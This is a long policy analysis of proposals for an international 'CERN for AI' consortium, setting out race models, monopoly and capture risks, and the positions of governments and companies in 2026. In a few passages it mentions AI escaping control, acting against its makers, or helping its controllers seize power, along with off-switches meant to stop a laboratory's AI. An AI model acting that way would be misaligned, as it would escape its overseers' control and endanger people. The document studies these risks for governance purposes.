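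Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has the most detailed plan for merging. In Brundage's version of a "CERN for AI", companies and countries would first develop very secure chips and data centres together. They would then share safety research, have each company's experts test the others' models, and agree on rules for training more powerful ones. They would combine their resources to build AI well beyond human ability only after those steps, and would then distribute weaker versions around the world. Brundage puts security first because anything the partners built without it would probably get stolen.

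Companies could contribute to the consortium gradually rather than all at once. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on. They could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have joined. If every company tripled its share every six months, it would go from 1% to 81% in two years. Even the first step would be large, since 1% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about $7 billion. But a company could cheat by contributing its oldest chips, so the partners would have to measure useful computing power instead of counting machines.

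Brundage expects the companies to achieve more by merging than the sum of what they could do separately, because they often surprise one another with new abilities and so must have different secrets to combine. One difficulty is that antitrust law might forbid them to cooperate this closely without special permission from governments. Brundage also concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and wants the founders to decide in advance how they would wind it down.

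Brundage doesn't settle whether rival frontier projects would be illegal. Merging would give the partners a lead over outsiders, but if making their AI safe took longer than expected, they could slow down only as far as that lead allowed. To slow down further, they would need some restraint on rival projects.

### What happened to Europe's "CERN for AI"

In July 2024, von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council where the EU could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". CFG thought the project was "on solid ground" because she had carried out major policies before.

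In its 2025 plans, the Commission turned the promise into RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. CFG asked for a central hub where researchers would build trustworthy general-purpose models, with priority access to the public share of the gigafactories' computing power. Researchers could have started immediately on rented machines.

RAISE turned out quite differently. When it launched in Dublin on 15 October 2026, the Commission invited companies and foundations to donate model access, computing time, data and training to scientists. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the French company Mistral were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes a new website that helps researchers find data, expertise and computing power. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle*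 (2026) puts the starting budget at €107 million. RAISE may well help scientists, but it doesn't build frontier models, and it relies partly on the companies that von der Leyen's project was supposed to make Europe less dependent on.

In October 2025 the Commission had also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring industry and academics together to work on advanced models. The initiative sounded more like a way to coordinate existing organizations than a new laboratory.

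Hoos and Irgens, who lead the research network CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), complained about this tendency in February 2026. According to CESAER's summary, they warn against diluting or repackaging the idea of a "CERN for AI" and consider the EU's initiatives too weak to deserve the name. They want one research centre with a treaty, public control and long-term funding. The launch of RAISE eight months later largely confirmed their complaint.

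Europe came closer to a joint laboratory on 2 December 2026, when seven countries launched EFAI in Paris. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a historic public-private initiative for European research. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

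EFAI is small for a frontier laboratory. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says the countries would pool 100 million hours of chip time a year to study new designs, such as models of the physical world. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, whereas CFG wanted the equivalent of 400,000. EFAI might find a promising design with that much computing power, but it couldn't train many frontier models. It also lacks the mainly public funding that Hoos and Irgens admire in CERN.

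None of these European schemes includes limits on AI development. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September 2026 (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), but The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) quotes an offer to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts. This approach is voluntary, and the Commission hasn't tied it to a shared laboratory.

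### Staff, pay and procurement

CFG budgets for 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year each. The total of €1.5 billion is about as much as CERN's entire annual budget. An average above the basic salary of the President of the European Commission would also be hard to defend to voters. Yet CFG notes that Google DeepMind has offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares to join, so even €500,000 might not attract the best people.

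Researchers care about more than pay, and CFG argues that they left universities for companies largely to get more computing power. It notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from industry by offering large projects and the freedom to pursue them. Reddel and Pataki suggest hiring a few famous scientists first, because others will want to work with them. CFG would also keep the laboratory outside the Commission so that the laboratory could set its own salaries.

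Restrictions on national development would make recruitment easier because the consortium would be the only place where anyone could legally train the most powerful models. It wouldn't have to match every offer from a competing frontier laboratory. Some researchers would still prefer a well-paid job in narrow AI to one with strict secrecy and travel limits, and others might move to countries outside the agreement.

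Buying equipment would be at least as difficult. Reddel and Pataki call late delivery a chronic problem for European infrastructure, and recommend hiring managers who have already built large AI data centres. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI assembled a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months, while the EU has allowed almost two years between the call for gigafactories and their opening. Public tenders exist to prevent corruption and favouritism, but a laboratory that had to run one for every order would receive outdated chips. The founders could approve the budget and a list of suppliers in advance, let the director order within those limits, and have auditors check the purchases afterwards.

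If companies were barred from frontier training, the consortium might not need to build much. The companies would own data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They would still need many of the chips to serve customers, but the consortium could lease the rest. Leasing would be faster than building new data centres and would give the companies some income in return for stopping frontier training.

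## Would one central project reduce the danger or concentrate it?

If frontier development stopped everywhere else, the consortium could pause whenever a model worried its staff, without losing customers or falling behind. It could also apply one safety standard to every large training run in the world. But a mistake in that standard would affect every run, and whoever controlled the consortium's laboratory would control the most capable AI in existence.

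### How rivals make a leader less careful

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of an AI race. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus *s* wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

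Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can just beat it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. It can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity.

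A monopoly removes the follower, so nothing in the model stops the laboratory from choosing full safety. Lowering the enmity, *e*, can have the same effect. If the follower minded losing less because it would share in the winner's success, and *e* were 0.2, the same small lead would be enough for the leader to choose full safety.

A partial monopoly could backfire. Suppose the United States and its allies merged their projects and left China out. If the merger raised their lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level the leader could maintain would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

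Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and the model favors monopolies by assuming that a developer with no rivals would always choose full safety. A real one might be short of money or wrong about what is safe. In the model, danger also tends to rise as teams learn more about one another's abilities, which weakens the case for inspection. However, the model includes no way to punish a team for what it is doing, and making that possible is much of the point of inspection.

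An AI race may not always be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a model in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under some assumptions. Under the others, it is an assurance game, like Dalrymple's, and inspection alone might hold both sides back. The case for a consortium is stronger in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding both sides back then requires changing the payoffs, such as through sanctions or a share in a joint project.

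### What a single project puts at risk

When several developers each decide whether a model is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this problem by its usual name, the unilateralist's curse. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would clear it would be about 41%, compared with 10% for a single laboratory.

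The same arithmetic is a reason to avoid a monopoly in research. Suppose there are three promising ways to make AI safe, each with an independent 60% chance of working. A laboratory that pursues only one has a 60% chance of success, while trying all three raises the chance that at least one works to about 94%. The consortium could pay rival teams to try all three, but one management would still decide which teams kept their computers. Under a strict ban, a researcher who thought management was making a terrible mistake couldn't leave to test an alternative on large models elsewhere.

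A monopoly is also a more valuable target for thieves and coup plotters. A faction that wanted to control frontier AI today would have to take over several companies in at least two countries. With a monopoly, it would have to take over only one organization, and perhaps only the people who decide whom the AI obeys.

Countries left out of a central project might react badly. In the title of their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues list three risks of the AI race: the United States could lose it, it could start a war, and humans could lose control of the winner's AI. A project that included both the United States and China could reduce all three. Excluding China would leave the first risk in place and might make the second worse, because states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think such a war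 is unlikely for now, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons and partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They expect the danger to rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

They also see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could push it to start. If they are right, an American-led monopoly meant to keep ahead of China might prompt China to compete.

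Their paper gives joint projects only a few sentences. It predicts that an international monopoly would face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. It presents shared safety research as more promising, because it would make whoever first deploys superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. One country could start sharing alone, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have harmed Americans too. Sharing safety research is worthwhile whatever happens to the consortium, since it needs no ban or treaty. But it would not slow AI development if superintelligence were on course to arrive before the research was finished.

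### When a monopoly beats verified national development

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of the international options. It considers "verifiable limits", under which states and companies keep developing AI within agreed bounds and inspectors check compliance, and an international monopoly, under which nobody else has the means to build the most powerful systems. The comparison has no payoff model, but it gives conditions under which each option does better.

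| Circumstance | Favours verified national development | Favours a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| What states will let inspectors see | How their chips are being used | Only where the chips are |
| Time a cheat needs to gain a decisive lead | Longer than it takes to detect and stop the cheat | Shorter, unless the cheat must first catch up |
| Economies of scale | Weak | Strong enough for a pooled project to pull far ahead |
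| Risk that one state captures a shared body | High | Low |

The monopoly's main advantage is that it needs less intrusive monitoring. If countries may train some models but not others, inspectors have to examine the training itself. A government may have good military reasons to refuse, since a cyberweapon, unlike a missile, loses most of its value once a rival knows about it. With a monopoly, inspectors only need to find large collections of chips that shouldn't exist. That advantage shrinks if companies keep enormous data centres to run existing models and train narrow ones, as most proposals would allow, because inspectors then have to look inside those data centres too.

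Ordinary treaties rely on retaliation, but one successful violation in AI might leave nobody able to retaliate, so violations have to be stopped before they succeed. Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a secret project and governments need another three to stop it. Verified limits would then work only if a cheat needed more than seven months to gain a decisive lead. If a monopoly project were a year ahead, the cheat would need longer because it would have to catch up first.

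Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that caps on national development could make a race worse by holding several competitors level just short of a dangerous advance, which drives Δ towards zero in the race model. This is a strong argument against a cap that leaves many countries at the edge of a breakthrough, though it applies less to a lower cap with a wide margin.

Whether one central project would be safer than several national ones depends on how much competition damages safety and how well the consortium's rules prevent someone from capturing the project, and nobody has good estimates of either. If five national projects each had an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic accident, their combined risk would be about 10%. Counting capture as equally bad, a single project with the same 2% chance of an accident would be safer only if its risk of capture were below about 8%. If competition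 raised each national project's accident risk to 5%, the single project, still at 2%, would be safer with a capture risk of up to roughly 21%.

History doesn't settle whether one central project would reduce the danger or concentrate it. An international monopoly has no successful precedent, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear weapons, which served the same purpose better, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they add that no arms treaty since the mid-nineteenth century offers a precedent for verified limits on major powers. Their own list includes the INF Treaty of 1987, under which American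 and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

They conclude that it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible overall. They think the easiest multilateral arrangement to set up would be a non-proliferation regime, in which the leading states keep the technology and deny it to others. That would be enough only if those states eventually no longer had reason to take risks to get ahead of one another.

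### Could the laboratory become a world government?

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international monopoly might lack the physical means to dominate anybody. The hope is that it would be like a scientific agency that might know how to build a warhead but couldn't deliver one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains why this limit might not last.

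The argument assumes that engineers can make AI do what its controllers want. Somebody then has to decide what the model spec contains, and the obvious candidate is the project's board. If the AI then rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, whoever controlled the board could use it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a rival. The project would then decide what happened next in the world, including whether to give any power back.

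How likely this is depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it continues, and whether the project needs outsiders for chips, power or labour. MacAskill and Hadshar present it as one of several possibilities, and accept that competitors may soon catch up or bottlenecks may slow progress.

They think a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling, because its own government has an army and can take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chip factories. A consortium of several governments would be the hardest to stop from outside, because it would have more military power, might contain the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries able to oppose it. The strength that protects it from rivals would also prevent outsiders from correcting it, so almost all the checks on it would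 have to come from its own members.

Forethought prefers a project run by several governments to one run by a single government because, if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, as long as the voting rules gave them real power over the dominant member. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country, partly because the United States would refuse to hand over that much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

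A weaker argument rests on the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases that number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive adds only about one more. By that reasoning, it would hardly matter if an institution ignored nine tenths of the people it governed. The calculation is a good reason to fear dictatorship, but the people left out would rightly find it an unconvincing reason to exclude them.

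MacAskill and Hadshar want the rules to be explicitly temporary because nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, and people should be better at it later with AI's help. Until then, each country's share of the votes would be fixed so that no country could gain power by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They concede that fixed shares could become very unfair if populations changed that much.

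A promise to write fairer rules later would be hard to enforce against a project that could disarm everyone else, unless its members needed one another's consent to use the AI. The paper covers only what becomes more desirable if a world government is a serious possibility, and doesn't weigh every other consideration.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model would leave development to companies and let the world buy shares in them. In the single-company version, an "AGI Corp" based in the United States would sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including in rival countries. A country might be allowed to own up to 20%. Shares would carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and only citizens of countries that accepted common rules for AI could buy those with more than one.

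In the race model, sharing ownership of the leading developer across countries works by lowering *e*. A government whose citizens and pension funds owned part of the company would have less to lose if it won, and powerful people everywhere would have a personal reason to protect it from seizure. Shared ownership would also divide power between a company that builds the AI and a government that can forbid its products or shut down dangerous work, whereas a government-run consortium combines those roles.

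Its greatest strength is that it could be set up quickly, because company law already exists and private investors would supply much of the money. Governments wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty or raise hundreds of billions of dollars first.

Bostrom also defends the plan as fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates about 0.96 for an American project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares. The difference is small, and the comparison is with the least inclusive alternative. A consortium that gave every country some equity could do better than either. Wealthier people would also still have more votes under Bostrom's plan, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth.

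Bostrom stays neutral on whether his open investment plan should involve one company or several. If there are several, governments need only ordinary regulation, but a leading company that wants to pause for safety may have competitors close behind. A single company would require the same ban on rival projects as a consortium. The United States could license only AGI Corp, force other companies to merge with it, and press other countries to outlaw their own projects. Bostrom accepts that China might close its laboratories for a joint intergovernmental project but not for an American company. Open investment is therefore a good fallback if governments can't agree on a consortium, but a poor way to obtain a worldwide ban.

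Shares in AGI Corp are least useful where the danger is military. A Chinese fund could profit greatly from its shares while the American government used the company's models to defeat Chinese defences, so *e* might not fall much for China, the country that matters most.

### A network of public laboratories

Bengio argued in 2023 for several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different countries instead of one. They would study how to build safe AI and prepare defences in case an AI escaped control. If a government captured one laboratory, or one laboratory's AI acted against its makers, the others could respond with comparable systems.

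The laboratories could also check one another's work. Suppose a laboratory has to convince three others that its safety case is sound before it trains a larger model. If each of the three had an independent 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because researchers who read the same papers and use the same tests tend to miss the same things. The laboratories should therefore try different designs as well as employ different people.

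The network needs a rule about who may start a large training run. If each laboratory could decide for itself, the unilateralist's curse would return, and governments might start urging their own laboratory to finish first. As with a consortium's board, stopping a run should be easier than starting one, so all the laboratories would have to approve each run. This requirement would keep one careless laboratory from endangering the rest, but it would cause many delays.

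If five laboratories in a network shared a fixed supply of chips equally, each would have only a fifth of it, and thieves could try to steal the weights from any of the five sites. But the network would be more legitimate than a single site in the United States, because more countries would have laboratories and scientists able to contradict the leader.

With a network, the restrictions would have to exempt a short list of laboratories rather than one, and set a common limit on what any of them could train. Inspectors would have more permitted sites to watch, and governments left off the list would argue for a laboratory of their own. Unless private companies were restricted, the network would do excellent research but have little power over the pace of AI.

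### A few sites that many states can stop

A "multi-sovereign" design from 2026 would centralize AI development but share the power to stop it among member states. An international organization would move most of the world's frontier computing into one or a few monitored sites and supervise development there. It could withdraw access to advanced models from a state that misused them. Member states could also stop the organization by their own means, including off-switches that would work if perhaps 30% of them acted together.

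The last resort would be to destroy the site, so the data centres would be built in remote places where a strike would kill few people. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that housing a monopoly somewhere vulnerable would give every major power a crude "killswitch". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial precedent for keeping such targets visible, because it forbade each party to hide what the other's satellites were checking.

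If states could destroy the laboratory, they could stop it even if its leaders ignored every vote. This is the most serious answer to the problem of a laboratory that nobody outside can correct, but it works only while the AI depends on the laboratory's buildings. Destroying them would come too late if someone had already copied the weights elsewhere, or if the AI had helped its controllers build weapons.

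The design gives up some stability in exchange. With 20 members and a 30% threshold, any six could shut down systems that hospitals and power grids in the other 14 relied on, and they might threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute. A strike could also start a war if the site stood on the territory of a nuclear power. Neutral territory would reduce that danger, but the United States would then have to send many of its best chips abroad.

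The strongest argument for going this far is that equal access to AI might not end the competition. Two countries with identical models could still race to automate their factories, armies and governments, removing people from decisions because people are slow. The organization would therefore monitor how members use AI as well as which models anyone trains.

That makes its restrictions the most demanding of all these plans. They would cover the chips that run advanced models as well as those that train them, and the ban on outside development would extend to smaller and smaller projects as algorithms improved. Governments would have to let an international body monitor their ministries' and companies' daily use of AI, which is more intrusive than the inspections that a monopoly is supposed to make unnecessary.

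## Which governments and companies would take part?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to close its frontier AI projects in return for a share in a joint laboratory. Many officials and executives want more oversight of AI, but very few have called for a joint developer. The table sorts statements and agreements from 2026 by whether they call for building AI together, inspecting developers or limiting development. A dash means no clear call of that kind.

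| Who and when | Build together | Inspect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January | The last steps to AGI | — | A pause, if everyone joins |
| Mark Carney, Canada, January | Cooperation among democracies | — | — |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February | — | A body like the IAEA | — |
| White House accord, September | — | Outside evaluators, voluntarily | — |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September and November | — | Evaluators inside companies | Speed limits set by law |
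| Paris Call, 9 November | — | Outside testing, voluntarily | — |
| Trump and Xi, 19 November | — | — | "Minimum guardrails" |
| António Guterres, UN, 23 November | — | Independent oversight | Left to negotiation |
| OpenAI, 30 November | — | — | Shared limits on capability |
| EFAI's seven countries, 2 December | A research laboratory | — | — |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic, 4 December | — | — | Work on shared measures |

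### The companies

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to endorsing a ban paired with a joint laboratory. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He said "I think so", and described an "international CERN equivalent" where the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted at least some minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

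As Wright points out, this is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree. Hassabis's proposal also differs from MAGIC in that the companies would compete until AGI was close and only then merge. Somebody would have to decide when the final steps had begun, and whichever company was ahead would have a good reason to say they hadn't.

The leaders of all three companies spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February. Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally, which supports the idea of an inspectorate. He also warned against concentrating the technology in one company or country. Hassabis asked for regulation aimed at the most serious risks, and Amodei warned about misuse and about AI systems acting on their own. These remarks give reasons for some kind of oversight but don't commit anyone to a joint laboratory.

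OpenAI's leaders used to be more open to a multilateral consortium. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* covers a statement that Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published in 2023. They suggested that governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability. They also wanted an inspectorate.

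By 2026, OpenAI's proposals no longer included the joint project. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) argued for spreading power widely instead of leaving it with a few companies or governments. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published for OpenAI on 30 November, argues against exclusivity on the grounds that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for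 breaking the rules.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one set in FLOP. When a better training method improves predictions, perplexity falls, so regulators wouldn't need to lower the limit every year to keep up with training methods.

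Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same score can differ enormously in what they can do. A limit on perplexity would push companies to shift effort to that second stage.

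Comparing scores across companies is also difficult. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. An inspectorate could make scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text, but the companies would have to give it access to their models.

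Amodei has the most detailed plan, and it excludes a general ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In the second essay, Amodei asks for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and for the United States to keep its export controls on China.

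*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan in September, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic by December. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A speed limit on AI development tends to keep companies in their current order, while a consortium would abolish that order. This may be one reason a leading company proposes a speed limit rather than a consortium.

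Some of the companies' scientists have gone further than their employers in asking governments to act. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz were among more than 20 people who wrote a September paper on automated AI research. They urged governments to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", but wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their companies to anything.

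### The governments

The United States prefers voluntary testing at home and export controls abroad. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws but doesn't create any. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, had already rejected global governance of AI outright.

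Washington can still stop a company. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An executive order had set up a supposedly voluntary framework that same month for showing models to the government before release. A national ban would therefore need fewer new powers and institutions than its supporters sometimes assume, although forcing a company to withdraw a finished model is easier than finding and stopping a training run.

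China is publicly more supportive of international bodies. Since July 2025 it has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would coordinate development and rules and help poorer countries use AI. China proposed it as a forum, not a laboratory or an inspectorate, and members wouldn't give up frontier development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open ‘AI comm channel’* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

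The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their parallel announcements of a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is useful, but it wouldn't let either country inspect the other's models. An American tester could explain a good test for dangerous biological knowledge without either country finding out whether the other had used it.

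Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't specify a definition, and any limit on it would need one. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China. Washington sees the guardrails and the chip restrictions as compatible, but they would be hard to combine with a consortium in which China had a fair share of the computers.

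Smaller groups of states have agreed to slightly more oversight. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so it lacks both leading AI powers and the company whose chief executive has spoken most warmly about a CERN for AI.

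Two weeks later Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked other countries to commit to keeping AI under human control, as Faisal reports. Such a framework or commitment could eventually support an inspectorate, but neither statement is an endorsement of a joint developer. Burnham's government had rejected a ban on superintelligence a few months earlier.

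The clearest government support for building AI together comes from countries that don't have a leading AI company. Canadian prime minister Carney said at Davos in January that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. EFAI and the Oxford Martin proposal for "bridge powers" follow the same reasoning. The purpose of these plans is independence, which a later ban on national development would threaten. A government that had spent billions to stop depending on American AI would hesitate to close its new laboratory and rely on a consortium with an American majority.

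### What the leading country would gain

Proposals usually offer the United States help from other countries with the cost, which would matter mainly if Congress wouldn't pay for the whole project. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would hold 52% of the equity. If countries got the reserved 10% of equity for free and the other shareholders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay 52/90, or about 58%, of the cost for 52% of the profits. On a $1 trillion project, it would save about $422 billion compared with building alone, but it would pay 11% more for each dollar of profit.

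Foreign talent doesn't give Washington a strong reason to take part either, because American companies already recruit many of the world's best researchers. Other governments would contribute more by helping to enforce the ban. Only the Dutch government can reliably stop ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to a country that breaks the ban, and only South Korea can reliably block sales of most of the specialized memory used in AI chips. A treaty that required these governments to keep supplying the project, and to refuse everyone who broke the rules, might be worth more to Washington than their money. In return, Washington would have to let them block some decisions.

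These supplier countries should be among the easiest to recruit. None has a leading frontier AI company, so they would gain a lot from a share in the consortium relative to what they would give up. They also have bargaining power now that may fade if other countries learn to make the same equipment. But a strict ban would reduce demand for the products that give them this power. If companies stopped buying chips for frontier training, TSMC and the memory makers would lose orders unless the consortium bought the chips instead, and their governments would see those losses before any dividends.

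Each supplier country also has less leverage when it acts alone. If the Netherlands refused to ship new machines, TSMC could keep making chips on those it already has, at least until they needed parts. The United States could also retaliate, since Dutch machines contain American components and South Korea depends on American troops. A coalition of suppliers would be harder to pressure, but it would probably need Taiwan, which MacAskill's plan leaves out of the founding group.

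### What the companies would lose

A consortium that hired one contractor would leave the other companies without a frontier AI business. Suppose five companies each expect an equal chance of winning the contract. On average, a company would gain only if the contract were worth more than five times the frontier business it would lose. A company that thought it had an 80% chance would need the contract to be worth only more than 1.25 times that business. The favourite might therefore support the project while the other four lobbied against it.

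Basu cites reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Those valuations depend heavily on models that don't exist yet. If a ban halved their combined value of $3.4 trillion, investors would lose $1.7 trillion and would fight for compensation in Congress and in court. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it might lose a smaller part of its business, which could make it easier for Hassabis to talk about pooling the last steps.

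Companies would lose less under a milder limit, such as the 10²⁷ FLOP in "Intelsat for AGI", or if the consortium hired several contractors or paid each one for the work it hands over. These measures would make the consortium more expensive, but governments would probably have to pay for some of the companies' consent even if they had the legal power to proceed without it.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed to slow AI development together might also be breaking antitrust law. In the United States, competitors generally can't agree to restrict what they produce, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement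 on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. The case could still discourage cooperation because lawyers will tell executives to stop discussing limits with competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

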